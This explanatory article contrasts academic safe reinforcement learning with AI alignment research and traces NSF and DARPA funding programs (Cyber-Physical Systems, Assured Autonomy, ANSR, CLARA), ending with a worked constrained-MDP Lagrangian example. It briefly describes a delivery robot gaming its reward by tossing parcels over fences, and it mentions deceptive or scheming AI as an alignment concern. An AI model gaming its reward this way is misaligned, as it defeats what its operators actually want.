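# Government Science Agencies and Academic Safe Reinforcement Learning

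## Two research communities concerned with safe AI

Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) is a branch of machine learning that builds systems that learn by trial and error and must stay within stated safety limits. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Researchers in both fields describe their work as AI safety, but they mostly form separate communities. The safe-RL community consists largely of academics in control engineering, robotics, reinforcement learning theory and formal methods (techniques for proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification). US public agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) have funded this kind of research since the 2000s. The alignment community works in AI companies, non-profits and some universities,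 and it developed with support from other funders.

### Reinforcement learning and a delivery robot

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton for laying its foundations, explains in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM) how RL differs from supervised learning. In supervised learning, a system compares its answers with correct ones and reduces the error. An RL system has no correct answers to compare with, only a score. Barto compares this to a filmmaker who sees only the percentage of a film's reviews that are favourable. The filmmaker can't tell from that number what would have improved the film, and so has to try something different next time and see whether the percentage rises.

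A wheeled robot delivers parcels along city pavements and must not hit people. At each step its sensors register a state, which is whatever matters about the situation, such as the robot's position and speed, the kerb and nearby pedestrians. The robot then performs an action, such as turning or braking. The situation changes, partly by chance, and the robot receives a new state and a number called the reward. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) describes the same loop. The engineers decide what earns reward, which might be ten points for every parcel delivered, less a fraction of a point for every minute on the road. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes the policy over a very large number of trials to increase the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explicitly defines that total as an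 average over chance events, so a robot can score very well and still knock someone over once in ten thousand trips.

Learning itself carries a risk, because the robot can only discover a better route or a better way round a crowd by trying things it has not done before, which researchers call exploration. In the simplest scheme that Barto describes, the system usually takes the action with the best estimated reward and occasionally takes a different one. On a pavement, that different action may be a swerve into a pedestrian. Safe exploration is learning by trial and error without causing serious harm during the trials. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2012 paper by García and Fernández, addresses how a learner can avoid or at least minimise damage from exploration. Their algorithm starts from a robust but mediocre behaviour and improves it safely.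 They tested it on automatic car parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and a business-management task.

The engineers could subtract points from the robot's reward for each collision with a pedestrian, but if the penalty is too small, the best-scoring policy may accept occasional collisions in exchange for faster deliveries. Safe RL usually adds a second signal, the cost, which engineers measure separately from the reward. The robot's cost might rise by one each time it touches a person. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost stays below a limit. Specialists call this problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prevalent way of posing safe-RL problems.

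The limit can apply to the average cost over a whole trip or to every single step. "Never touch anyone" is a limit on every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that learning algorithms have difficulty with such hard limits, so engineers often enforce them with a separate component that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Choosing the cost also takes judgement. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn that a loose cost function may fail to keep the system safe while it learns, and that a very strict one can ruin its performance. For example, a delivery robot might stay in the depot if any trip would risk exceeding its limit.

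### Stated limits and unstated goals

Engineers can write down the rule that a robot must not hit people. A bumper sensor registers contact, a laser measures distance, and two people who watch a recording will nearly always agree on whether the robot hit someone. Following the rule may still be very hard. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car approaching stopped traffic at high speed. Accelerating doesn't cause a crash immediately, but a few moments later braking can no longer prevent one. The controller therefore has to calculate in advance which situations it will be able to get out of. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system by feedback, supplies most of the tools for that calculation.

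The robot's owners may also want it to be a *good* delivery robot. It should not leave a parcel in the rain, block a wheelchair ramp, ring the bell at three in the morning or frighten the dog, and it should make way for somebody who is plainly in a hurry. Nobody can list every such requirement. The reward counts parcels whose status is "delivered", so a policy that tosses parcels over garden fences earns the full reward. The engineers can add a rule against this, but the rule will fix only that problem.

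The difficulty in alignment is specifying what people want, which a better controller does not solve. A delivery robot with a poorly specified reward can throw every parcel over a fence even if it never touches a pedestrian. A robot whose reward matches its owners' wishes perfectly may still skid on wet leaves into a child. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore call alignment complementary to safe RL and suggest combining the two, using constraints to keep the system safe and better rewards to give it the correct objective.

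The worry about purposes is much older than present AI. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that we should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire," a passage that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes as a starting point. The most widely used practical response is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. For the delivery robot, people might watch recorded trips in pairs and pick the better one each time. A second model would learn to predict their choices, and its predictions would serve as the reward. People can then convey preferences they could never have listed, but the result depends on what they see, and people who see only a photograph of the doorstep will reward the robot for good photographs.

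Bajcsy and Fisac draw a similar distinction between human values and human needs. The system maximises an objective that contains the values, but it must satisfy the needs at all times, as hard constraints, because violating them can do irreparable damage. Their second example shows that this distinction is less clear for systems other than cars. A child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. If the chatbot recommends taking a bowl, the child may later put a metal one in the microwave, so a safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl at the outset. To apply a limit such as "do not let the child come to harm", the chatbot would need to represent countless facts like the danger of metal in microwaves. Bajcsy and Fisac concede that such constraints are hard to specify exhaustively by hand, so in open conversation the limits start to present the same problem as the goals, which nobody can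 write down.

### Who works on what, and what they call safety

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gave safe RL its standard definition: learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, during learning, use, or both. The typical application is a cyber-physical system, meaning a computer-controlled physical machine or network, such as a car, an aircraft or a power grid. Kushwaha and colleagues list constraints such as torque limits on robot arms, minimum distances between cars and altitude corridors for drones, as well as some medical ones, such as maximum drug doses.

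Safe reinforcement learning has drawn on control theory since at least 2002, when Perkins and Barto published *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their learning system could choose only among controllers that engineers had designed so that switching between them in any order was safe. The system could therefore choose poorly without causing danger.

Alignment researchers start by asking whether AI systems behave as people intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the field of AI safety to the mid-2010s, with alignment as its initial focus. Much of the work concerns general-purpose systems, particularly the large language models behind chatbots. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), for example, reviews techniques meant to prevent catastrophic risks from highly capable systems of this type.

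AI safety research has shifted quickly towards attacking and constraining deployed models. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside them), fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The combined share of robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, dropped from 17.6% to 0.6%. The early percentages are rough, because shares are unstable in years with fewer than fifty papers, but the shift is large.

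The two communities also use the word "safety" differently. In safe RL it usually means the absence of physical harm, to people or to the machine. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that should never take an action which irrevocably harms its own hardware, whether it is exploring or not. Alignment researchers count a wider set of failures. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) names deceptive or scheming behaviour and existential risk among their central concerns, and a chatbot that misleads its user is unsafe in this sense even if nobody gets hurt. (That paper measures a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, where over 80% of collaborations stay on one side or the other.)

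These are tendencies, with exceptions on each side. Gu and colleagues collect five definitions of safety from dictionaries and technical papers. One calls a system safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe. Another calls it safe if it acts, reasons and generalises in obedience to human desires, which is close to a definition of alignment. They also mention recommender systems that spread false or racially discriminatory information, a harm that collision sensors cannot detect.

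The table gives the main dates. Those for safe RL follow the history in Kushwaha and colleagues, with additions from the works above.

| Period | Safe-RL community | Alignment community |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Heger (1994) judges policies by their worst case; Altman (1999) publishes the theory of CMDPs | Wiener's warning of 1960 has no established research field behind it |
| 2000s | Perkins and Barto (2002) build a learner on control theory; Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) limit the probability of failure | Individual writers and small non-profits discuss the problem |
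| 2010–2015 | García and Fernández publish on safe exploration (2012) and then survey the field (2015) | The field takes formal shape towards the middle of the decade |
| 2016–2019 | Achiam and colleagues (2017) and Chow and colleagues (2018) publish algorithms for learning under constraints | Amodei and colleagues (2016) set out research problems in AI safety; Leike and colleagues (2017) release the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments; Ziegler and colleagues (2019) publish early work on RLHF |
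| 2020–2023 | Brunke and colleagues (2022) review safe learning in robotics; Gu and colleagues review the wider field | Ouyang and colleagues (2022) train language models with RLHF; ChatGPT reaches 100 million weekly users |
| 2024–2026 | Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) set out open problems for several systems that learn side by side | Attacks and safeguards dominate new papers; *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use |

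Both communities rely on reinforcement learning. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* lists robots that learn motor skills and chatbots trained with RLHF as products of one line of research, and notes that NSF grants supported Barto for decades.

### How a public grant works

A grant usually begins with a solicitation, an agency's published call for proposals, which sets out what the agency may fund and how it will judge applications. (NSF now calls these "notices of funding opportunity" and released twelve in August 2026, worth over $1.5 billion.) Researchers then have at least 90 days to write a proposal. According to NSF, a program officer, a scientist or engineer on the agency's staff, checks that the proposal follows the rules and in most cases then finds at least three outside experts to peer review it. The reviewers apply two criteria, which NSF's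 *How We Make Funding Decisions* defines as the potential to advance knowledge ("intellectual merit") and the potential to benefit society ("broader impacts").

Reviewers advise the program officer, who recommends which proposals to fund. The officer can also consider the balance of the whole portfolio, including what the agency already funds and whether a risky idea deserves a chance, so top marks from every reviewer do not guarantee an award. A division director approves the choice, and a grants officer commits the money. Lead researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for each award they receive. In 2020, only 36% of new lead researchers won their first award on the first attempt.

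NSF is a basic science agency. Its mission since 1950 has been "to promote the progress of science" (quoted in Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). Agencies with other kinds of missions fund research to meet their own needs. DARPA serves national security, the Air Force needs aircraft that work, and NASA is responsible for work in aviation and space flight.

DARPA also differs from NSF in procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) explains that DARPA program managers create new programs themselves, may use peer review but need not, and can end a disappointing project if the agency's leadership agrees. Their counterparts at NSF generally inherit existing programs and rely mainly on a review panel's rankings. DARPA's managers stay for three to five years, and the agency runs no laboratories, so it contracts the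 work out to companies, universities and others. Projects typically last four to six years and have well-defined measures of success, according to *The DARPA Model*. A program often funds several teams with rival approaches, and the manager may periodically bring them together to share what they have learned.

A professor with an idea about the delivery robot would therefore find that NSF and DARPA fund research differently. The professor could propose a purely theoretical question to NSF, such as how many trials a robot needs before its collision rate falls below a limit, and would have to convince other specialists that the answer matters. A DARPA manager might want a vehicle that crosses a crowded base without touching anyone, set the tests it must pass each year, and hire the professor's group alongside a defence contractor.

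The contrast is limited, because defense agencies also fund basic research and NSF is moving some way towards directed research. Basic research made up 15% of DARPA's funding in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. Barto and Sutton's work began in 1977 with money from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research for a project to examine an unorthodox theory of how the brain learns. Barto recalls that the sponsor asked only for annual reports and a final one. At NSF, Stone announces prizes and payments tied to milestones, and promises that when the agency gives direction it will "specify the objective, never the method". Stone also announces trials of "golden tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject.

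Expert review became a political matter in 2026. In April the National Science Board (2026), which approves NSF's review criteria, found that competition with expert review is the best method for awarding funds. In May the White House budget office proposed a rule for all federal grants. The rule would give political appointees approval power over awards and let agencies end active grants whenever agency priorities change, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026). NSF drafted matching changes to its own rules, received more than 3,200 comments and removed those provisions in late October. The government-wide rule is still pending, and Congress has barred the budget office from further action on it until 11 December 2026, according to *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026).

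## How US agencies built a research program on safe learning machines

### NSF and cyber-physical systems

US agencies first funded this research as part of a broader subject, cyber-physical systems. In August 2007 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. In line with the council's recommendations, NSF's computing and engineering directorates started a joint program the next year. Their call for proposals, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, lists aerospace, healthcare, energy and manufacturing among the sectors that stood to benefit.

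The program's founders thought that engineers had no good way to reason about software and physical motion together. Computer science relies on discrete mathematics, which deals with separate steps and symbols, while engineering relies mostly on continuous mathematics, which deals with smoothly varying quantities such as speed. A programmer might prove that a delivery robot's software sends a stop command whenever a pedestrian comes within two metres, and a control engineer might calculate how far the robot slides on wet pavement once the brakes engage. To show that the robot will stop in time, someone still has to combine the two results and allow for the delay between sensor and brake. NSF wrote that without a theory for doing so, nobody could guarantee safety by design. Manufacturers relied on extensive testing instead, and certification had grown to more than half of a system's total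 cost.

In certification, an authority such as an aviation regulator decides whether a system is safe enough to use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a combination of how often a harm happens and how severe it is. A system is considered safe when this risk is below what society tolerates. Manufacturers in many industries present a "safety case", the evidence that their safeguards will work in the conditions they expect. The tolerable risk can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years without a fatal accident. Test flights alone could hardly establish a rate that low, so the evidence also has to come from analysis of the design.

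Proposals for the first competition were due in February 2009. NSF expected to spend about $30 million on 30 to 40 projects in that competition and $20–30 million in each later one. Small projects could receive up to $200,000 a year and medium ones up to $500,000 a year, both for three years, while large projects could receive up to $1 million a year for five years. Only US universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations could apply, and nobody could take part in more than two proposals a year.

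NSF asked every project to address at least one of three themes: scientific foundations, methods and tools, or working components and systems. Foundations included algorithms that let systems combining computing and physical parts operate safely in unpredictable environments. Methods included algorithms for "formally verifying properties of" such systems. Machine learning was not a separate theme. NSF especially valued work that spanned engineering and computer science, and wanted researchers to draw general principles from particular applications. Applicants therefore needed a problem in which correct behaviour had a mathematical definition, but they did not have to work on a particular vehicle. A proof that a whole class of controllers keeps a machine within its limits fitted this call well.

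NSF also set out to build a research community. Gill (2010), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, described existing research as "stove-piped", with each discipline working separately. Branicky, Gill and Midkiff (2008), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Initiative*, presented the program to transportation researchers in November 2008. The next month, according to NSF's *CPS Information Day*, the agency held a briefing in Arlington, Virginia, followed by an afternoon workshop on forming the new community. In its first call, NSF offered up to $200,000 a year for a "virtual organization" to connect the researchers and promised regular meetings of grant holders. Control engineers and formal-methods researchers thus had a shared funder and meetings several years before alignment took shape as a field.

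Later calls enlarged the program. NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Program Solicitation* (NSF 13-502) introduced "Frontier" projects of up to $7 million over four or five years, for problems that a set of smaller projects could not solve. NSF also announced that it was cooperating with other agencies on research relevant to their missions. By the grant holders' twelfth annual meeting in November 2022, learning had become a prominent topic. CPS-VO's *Intelligent Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) contains slides from a panel there on speeding up the certification of AI-enabled systems, where Francesco Borrelli of Berkeley spoke on safe learning. NSF has since archived the 2008 call and directs readers to a 2025 solicitation, NSF 25-543, as the latest version of that call.

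### Continual assurance

On 16 August, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a program to make systems such as driverless vehicles and drones more predictable. Its manager had briefed prospective applicants the day before. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, compared two braking systems. In the first, a driver presses a pedal and electronics carry the signal to the brakes. Engineers know how to show that this system is safe. In the second, a trained neural network uses camera input to decide when to brake to avoid a collision, while another learning component adjusts the control of the car. Engineers could not provide the same assurance for this system. Testing was not practical either, since a 2016 RAND Corporation report cited by Neema estimated that conventional testing would require 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

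Existing safety standards had a further problem. Their authors had written them mainly for machines with a human operator, and had assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* therefore set "continual assurance" as the goal. Engineers would provide assurance provisionally when they designed a system, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it during operation as the system and its surroundings changed. The program covered any "learning-enabled" system, meaning one with at least one component whose behaviour comes from learning. (NSF later used the same term for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy co-funded.)

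The central document in this scheme is an assurance case, which Neema defined as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence. For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it never hits a pedestrian. Two smaller claims could support this: the camera system notices every person within ten metres, and the robot can stop within five. Brake tests support the claim about stopping. The camera claim is harder to support because the engineers tested the system only on certain streets in certain weather. Neema called such evidence "conditional". It counts only under particular conditions, so a monitor on the robot has to check for them during each trip. If fog rolls in, the evidence no longer applies and the robot should slow down or stop.

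DARPA divided the work into four parts. Design teams would build tools to model, verify and simulate learning-enabled systems. Monitoring teams would develop algorithms for learning safely, along with monitors that enforce hard safety limits and detect when the surroundings no longer resemble the training data. Neema's slides list safe reinforcement learning under this part. Assurance-case teams would write software that re-evaluates a safety argument while the machine is running, and platform teams would supply vehicles and test problems. According to *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA also wanted to make learning algorithms inherently safe by building safety constraints into the learning process. Safe-RL researchers had been studying a similar problem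 with constrained Markov decision processes.

### How the call defined the problem

Neema gave applicants an example of a possible project, in which an autonomous ship has to follow a vessel that is trying to escape. The ship must obey COLREGS, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. In the first phase, the ship would learn to recognise other vessels and infer how they should behave under the regulations. In the second, it would use reinforcement or imitation learning to learn the other vessel's tactics and choose its own course. By the end it would learn how both ships move in the water, and the team would demonstrate the result on a physical stand-in for the ship. The team would have to deliver an assurance case in every phase, starting with one for obeying the regulations.

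A reinforcement learning researcher who joined such a project would receive a vehicle, a rulebook and a required form of evidence. The open questions were how to make a learned policy obey the rulebook and how to convince somebody else that it does. None of the program's four parts covered how to find out what the rules should be. This is reasonable for ships, which have long had written collision rules, but a researcher interested in goals that nobody can write down would have had difficulty fitting a proposal into the program.

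DARPA also wanted numbers. Neema gave a set of targets as an illustration and told applicants to develop quantitative measures of their own along the same lines:

| Measure | State in 2017 | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target | Phase 3 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design tools can handle | Just over 10 dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
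| Computing overhead of monitoring | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in a running assurance case | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

A dimension here is one of the quantities that describe the system's state, such as its speed or heading. If an engineer divides each quantity into just ten possible values, 10 dimensions produce ten billion combinations, and the target of 100 dimensions produces 10^100. It is impossible to check that many one at a time, so a tool has to prove facts about large groups of states at once. Meeting the target in the last row would reduce the number of physical trials to between 10 and 100, so nearly all the evidence would come from proofs, simulation and monitoring.

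Each proposal from a technology team had to describe at least one test problem, explain how to measure success on it, and list what the team would achieve by the end of each phase. It also had to explain how other groups could connect the team's tools to their own. DARPA planned to use two vehicle platforms to show that the methods did not depend on one kind of machine. Both had to be unclassified so that university groups could work on them. A platform team could not also win a technology contract, so the groups that set the tests did not build the tools. The program was planned to last 48 months, with a first phase of 18 months and two more of 15 months each.

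### Tests in the air, on land and under water

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle that ended the first phase. Boeing provided an aircraft simulation and a small test aircraft, and worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. The aircraft had to use learned components to taxi along the centreline and avoid obstacles. Berkeley's toolkit, VerifAI, helped engineers analyse the system in advance by modelling uncertain surroundings. The team also built a method that detects abnormal inputs during operation and picks a safe response. When an obstacle appeared during the live test, the aircraft steered around it. When the camera image became noisy or something blocked the view, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.

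Collins also led a group with Stanford University, Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. The group explains on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal that learned components are a problem for aviation regulators because civil certification assumes that engineers can completely specify and verify a component's behaviour before anyone uses it. The group wrote a formal contract for each component and reasoned about how the contracts fit together. For a taxiing aircraft, the contract for a vision network might be that its estimate of the distance to the centreline is never wrong by more than a metre. The contract for the steering might be that the aircraft stays on the taxiway whenever the estimate is that accurate. If both contracts hold, the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Nobody can check the network on every possible image, so a monitor looks for signs that the network is breaking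 its contract. In the demonstration, the group put a simulated defect into a learned component on Boeing's taxiing system, and the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is useful evidence that the arrangement works, but the group chose the defect itself, and a monitor may do less well against faults its designers did not think of.

On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. The researchers first used mathematical analysis to find situations in which a neural network might behave unexpectedly, then simulated those situations to confirm that they led to unsafe behaviour. They next used the real vehicle, which had to follow a planned path around obstacles. A learned component classified the points from a laser scanner as ground or non-ground. DARPA reports that this component provably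 satisfied certain mathematical correctness properties and performed significantly better than a baseline system. Such a proof covers only the properties the researchers specified, which may omit something that matters on a real path.

In the underwater test, an autonomous vehicle from Vanderbilt University, the University of Pennsylvania and Northrop Grumman inspected structures on the seafloor without a map of the area. Previously, operators had to give such a vehicle detailed, multi-step instructions. With the learned component, it needed only basic guidance and used much less time and energy. Vanderbilt built ALC, a set of tools for training, testing and verifying learned components in one place.

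Vanderbilt's researchers also worked on recognising unfamiliar situations. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors that use neural networks such as autoencoders, which learn to compress ordinary images and then reconstruct them. An autoencoder usually reconstructs an unfamiliar image badly, so the monitor judges how unusual a new image is by comparing its reconstruction error with the errors on a set of ordinary images. The group evaluated the monitors on airport images, a driving simulator and an underwater vehicle. The software company Galois had a separate project in the program, which, according to its *Assured Learning*, aimed to develop a framework for testing and verifying machines with learned controllers and for measuring how much assurance the engineers have.

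These demonstrations show that university methods could run on real vehicles within 18 months, but they give less evidence of how safe the vehicles became. DARPA's public announcement describes successes without giving failure rates, and it does not compare the results with the targets for monitoring overhead or reduced testing that Neema had presented in 2017. Neema called the tests significant progress but said important work remained before the technology could be deployed. The second phase was to cover more hazards and make the systems more robust to changes in their surroundings.

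DARPA had promised publicly available software for commercial as well as military use, and it released the program's tools through a site it set up, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), which evaluates military systems before they enter full service, summarises the program on its page *Assured Autonomy* (2022). New kinds of safety evidence would eventually have to convince this office, among others.

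### What the programs cost

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for Assured Autonomy in fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019. The agency requested $25.6 million for 2020, attributing the increase to faster development and tests on several vehicles. The three years total about $59 million, a large amount for a university research field. By comparison, NSF had planned to spend $20–30 million a year on all of cyber-physical systems. The 2020 request was still only about 0.7% of DARPA's total funding for that year, which the Congressional Research Service gives as $3.46 billion.

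| Program | Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NSF Cyber-Physical Systems | First competition, 2009 | About $30 million planned |
| NSF Cyber-Physical Systems | Later competitions | $20–30 million each planned |
| DARPA Assured Autonomy | 2018 | $15.7 million |
| DARPA Assured Autonomy | 2019 | $17.5 million |
| DARPA Assured Autonomy | 2020 | $25.6 million requested |
| DARPA ANSR | 2023 | $9.6 million |
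| DARPA ANSR | 2024 | $14 million |
| DARPA ANSR | 2025 | $19 million |
| DARPA ANSR | 2026 | $4 million |

The NSF and DARPA amounts are not fully comparable. NSF money goes mainly to researchers and their students, while a DARPA budget also pays for aircraft, vehicles and the companies that run the tests. Some of the Assured Autonomy budget therefore did not go to universities.

### From vehicles to logical proofs

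In 2022, DARPA invited proposals for a program called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR in the table). Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic, while neural networks learn patterns from data. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), ANSR is based on the idea that a system deeply combining the two would cope better with new situations and provide evidence that people can use to decide whether to trust it. Assured Autonomy had mostly left neural networks as they were and added checks around them, but ANSR's researchers were to change how the learning system itself works.

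ANSR's budget fell from $19 million in 2025 to $4 million in 2026. Forecast International attributes the drop to a reorganisation of DARPA's budget and, probably, to the program nearing its end. The drop does not necessarily mean that DARPA has lost interest in the subject.

DARPA was already preparing another program. At an information session in February, Grosof (2026) presented *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a plan for AI systems made up of many smaller systems, some of which learn while others reason with explicit rules. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, one part of CLARA develops the high-assurance methods and the other builds software libraries that let those methods work together.

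CLARA also changes what DARPA means by assurance. In Assured Autonomy, assurance mainly meant evidence that a vehicle would stay safe. Grosof defines it as "verifiability with strong explainability", with automatic logical proofs of a system's outputs. Grosof's example is a pilot project on bank regulation, in which software answered questions about whether a transaction complied with a Federal Reserve rule. Each answer came with a proof that a compliance officer could follow line by line. Grosof reports that the software was about a thousand times faster than a largely manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms.

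Proofs of this kind can take far too long to compute when a system is complicated or uncertain. A complete probability model of 600 true-or-false statements needs a number for each of 2^600 combinations, or more than 10^180 numbers. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the model needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. Grosof wants teams to exploit structure like this so that computing time grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The groups must really be independent, because a model that wrongly assumes they are can produce a valid proof of a false conclusion.

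CLARA's targets require each team's system to be fully verifiable and to make no more errors than the best existing system. In the 15-month first phase, the system must combine at least one learning technique with one reasoning technique, and in the nine-month second phase it must add another learning technique. An independent group sets the test scenarios. One applicant asked whether logical proofs were sufficient evidence of explainability, or whether teams should plan studies with human participants. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that it did not expect teams, other than the independent evaluators, to need to plan for the ethics approval that such studies require. A team can therefore meet its own targets without showing that people understand the explanations.

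The potential uses are also broader than those of Assured Autonomy. Grosof lists supply chains, wargames, medical guidance and "kill webs", which are networks that link sensors and decision-makers to weapons. A rule in such a network might forbid an attack too close to a school bus. Grosof wants engineers to build such rules into the models rather than enforce them from outside, for example with a safety filter that checks each action. Grosof also says future systems may "robustly" follow intent, which is very close to the aim of alignment research. But Grosof lists this as a possible benefit, and none of the program's targets measures it.

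Meanwhile, the Pentagon has asked for far more money to put autonomous weapons into use. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The group develops and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. The request is more than two thousand times what DARPA requested for Assured Autonomy in 2020, although a request for fielding weapons is not directly comparable with a research budget. Ernst also warned that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the people who wrote its policy on autonomous weapons had not foreseen.

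## Constrained reinforcement learning

DARPA wanted researchers in Assured Autonomy to build safety constraints into the learning process. Constrained reinforcement learning does this with the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book.

### The formula and the Lagrangian method

A CMDP consists of an ordinary RL problem plus a cost c for each action in each state and a limit d. Every policy then has two scores. Its expected discounted reward, J_r, is the average over chance events of

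r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The expected discounted cost, J_c, is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. The problem is to

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d.

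Kushwaha and colleagues explain that engineers can solve this exactly with linear programming if they know every transition probability and there are few states. A robot on a real pavement has far too many states for that, and nobody knows the probabilities, so it has to learn from trials.

Most learning methods turn the limit into a price. They combine the two scores in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

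L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. The term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L for a given λ is also the best policy for an ordinary RL problem with reward r − λc. Any standard RL algorithm can look for it. The method then has to find the right price, which is the λ that makes the highest achievable L as low as possible. For a fixed policy, L changes with λ at the rate d − J_c, so a small step downhill gives the update

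new λ = λ + α(J_c − d), or zero if this is negative

where α is a step size. The price rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy has room to spare.

Suppose the delivery robot repeatedly chooses between a fast route across a crowded square and a slow route around it. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1. The slow route earns 4 and has no cost. The average cost may not exceed 0.2. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward is 4 + 6p and its average cost is p. The best permitted policy therefore takes the fast route 20% of the time and earns an average reward of 5.2.

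In this example the Lagrangian is 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.2). The robot does best by always going fast when λ is below 6, and by never going fast when λ is above 6. At exactly 6 the two routes are equally good, because the fast route's reward minus the penalty is 10 − 6 = 4, the same as the slow route's reward. The right value of λ is therefore 6, which is also the reward the robot gives up for each unit of cost it avoids. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.6 to its average reward.

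Repeated updates to λ make the robot go fast 20% of the time, which no fixed value of λ would do. If λ starts at 0 and α is 1, the robot goes fast for eight rounds, and λ rises by 0.8 each round until it reaches 6.4. The robot then goes slow, and λ falls by 0.2 each round until it is below 6 and the robot goes fast again. Four slow rounds cancel the increase from one fast round, so in the long run the robot goes fast one round in five.

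This policy meets the limit on average, but the robot still takes the costly action about two hundred times in a thousand choices. That may be acceptable if a cost of 1 means making a pedestrian step aside, but few people would call the robot safe if it means knocking one over.

### Why a price can replace a limit

For any λ, the highest achievable L is at least as large as the best reward within the limit, because the term λ(J_c − d) does not reduce L for a policy within the limit. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward. In the example, the bound is 10 − 0.8λ for λ up to 6 and 4 + 0.2λ above that. Its lowest value is 5.2, which equals the reward of the best permitted policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the limit. When the gap is zero, finding the λ that gives the lowest bound amounts to solving the original problem.

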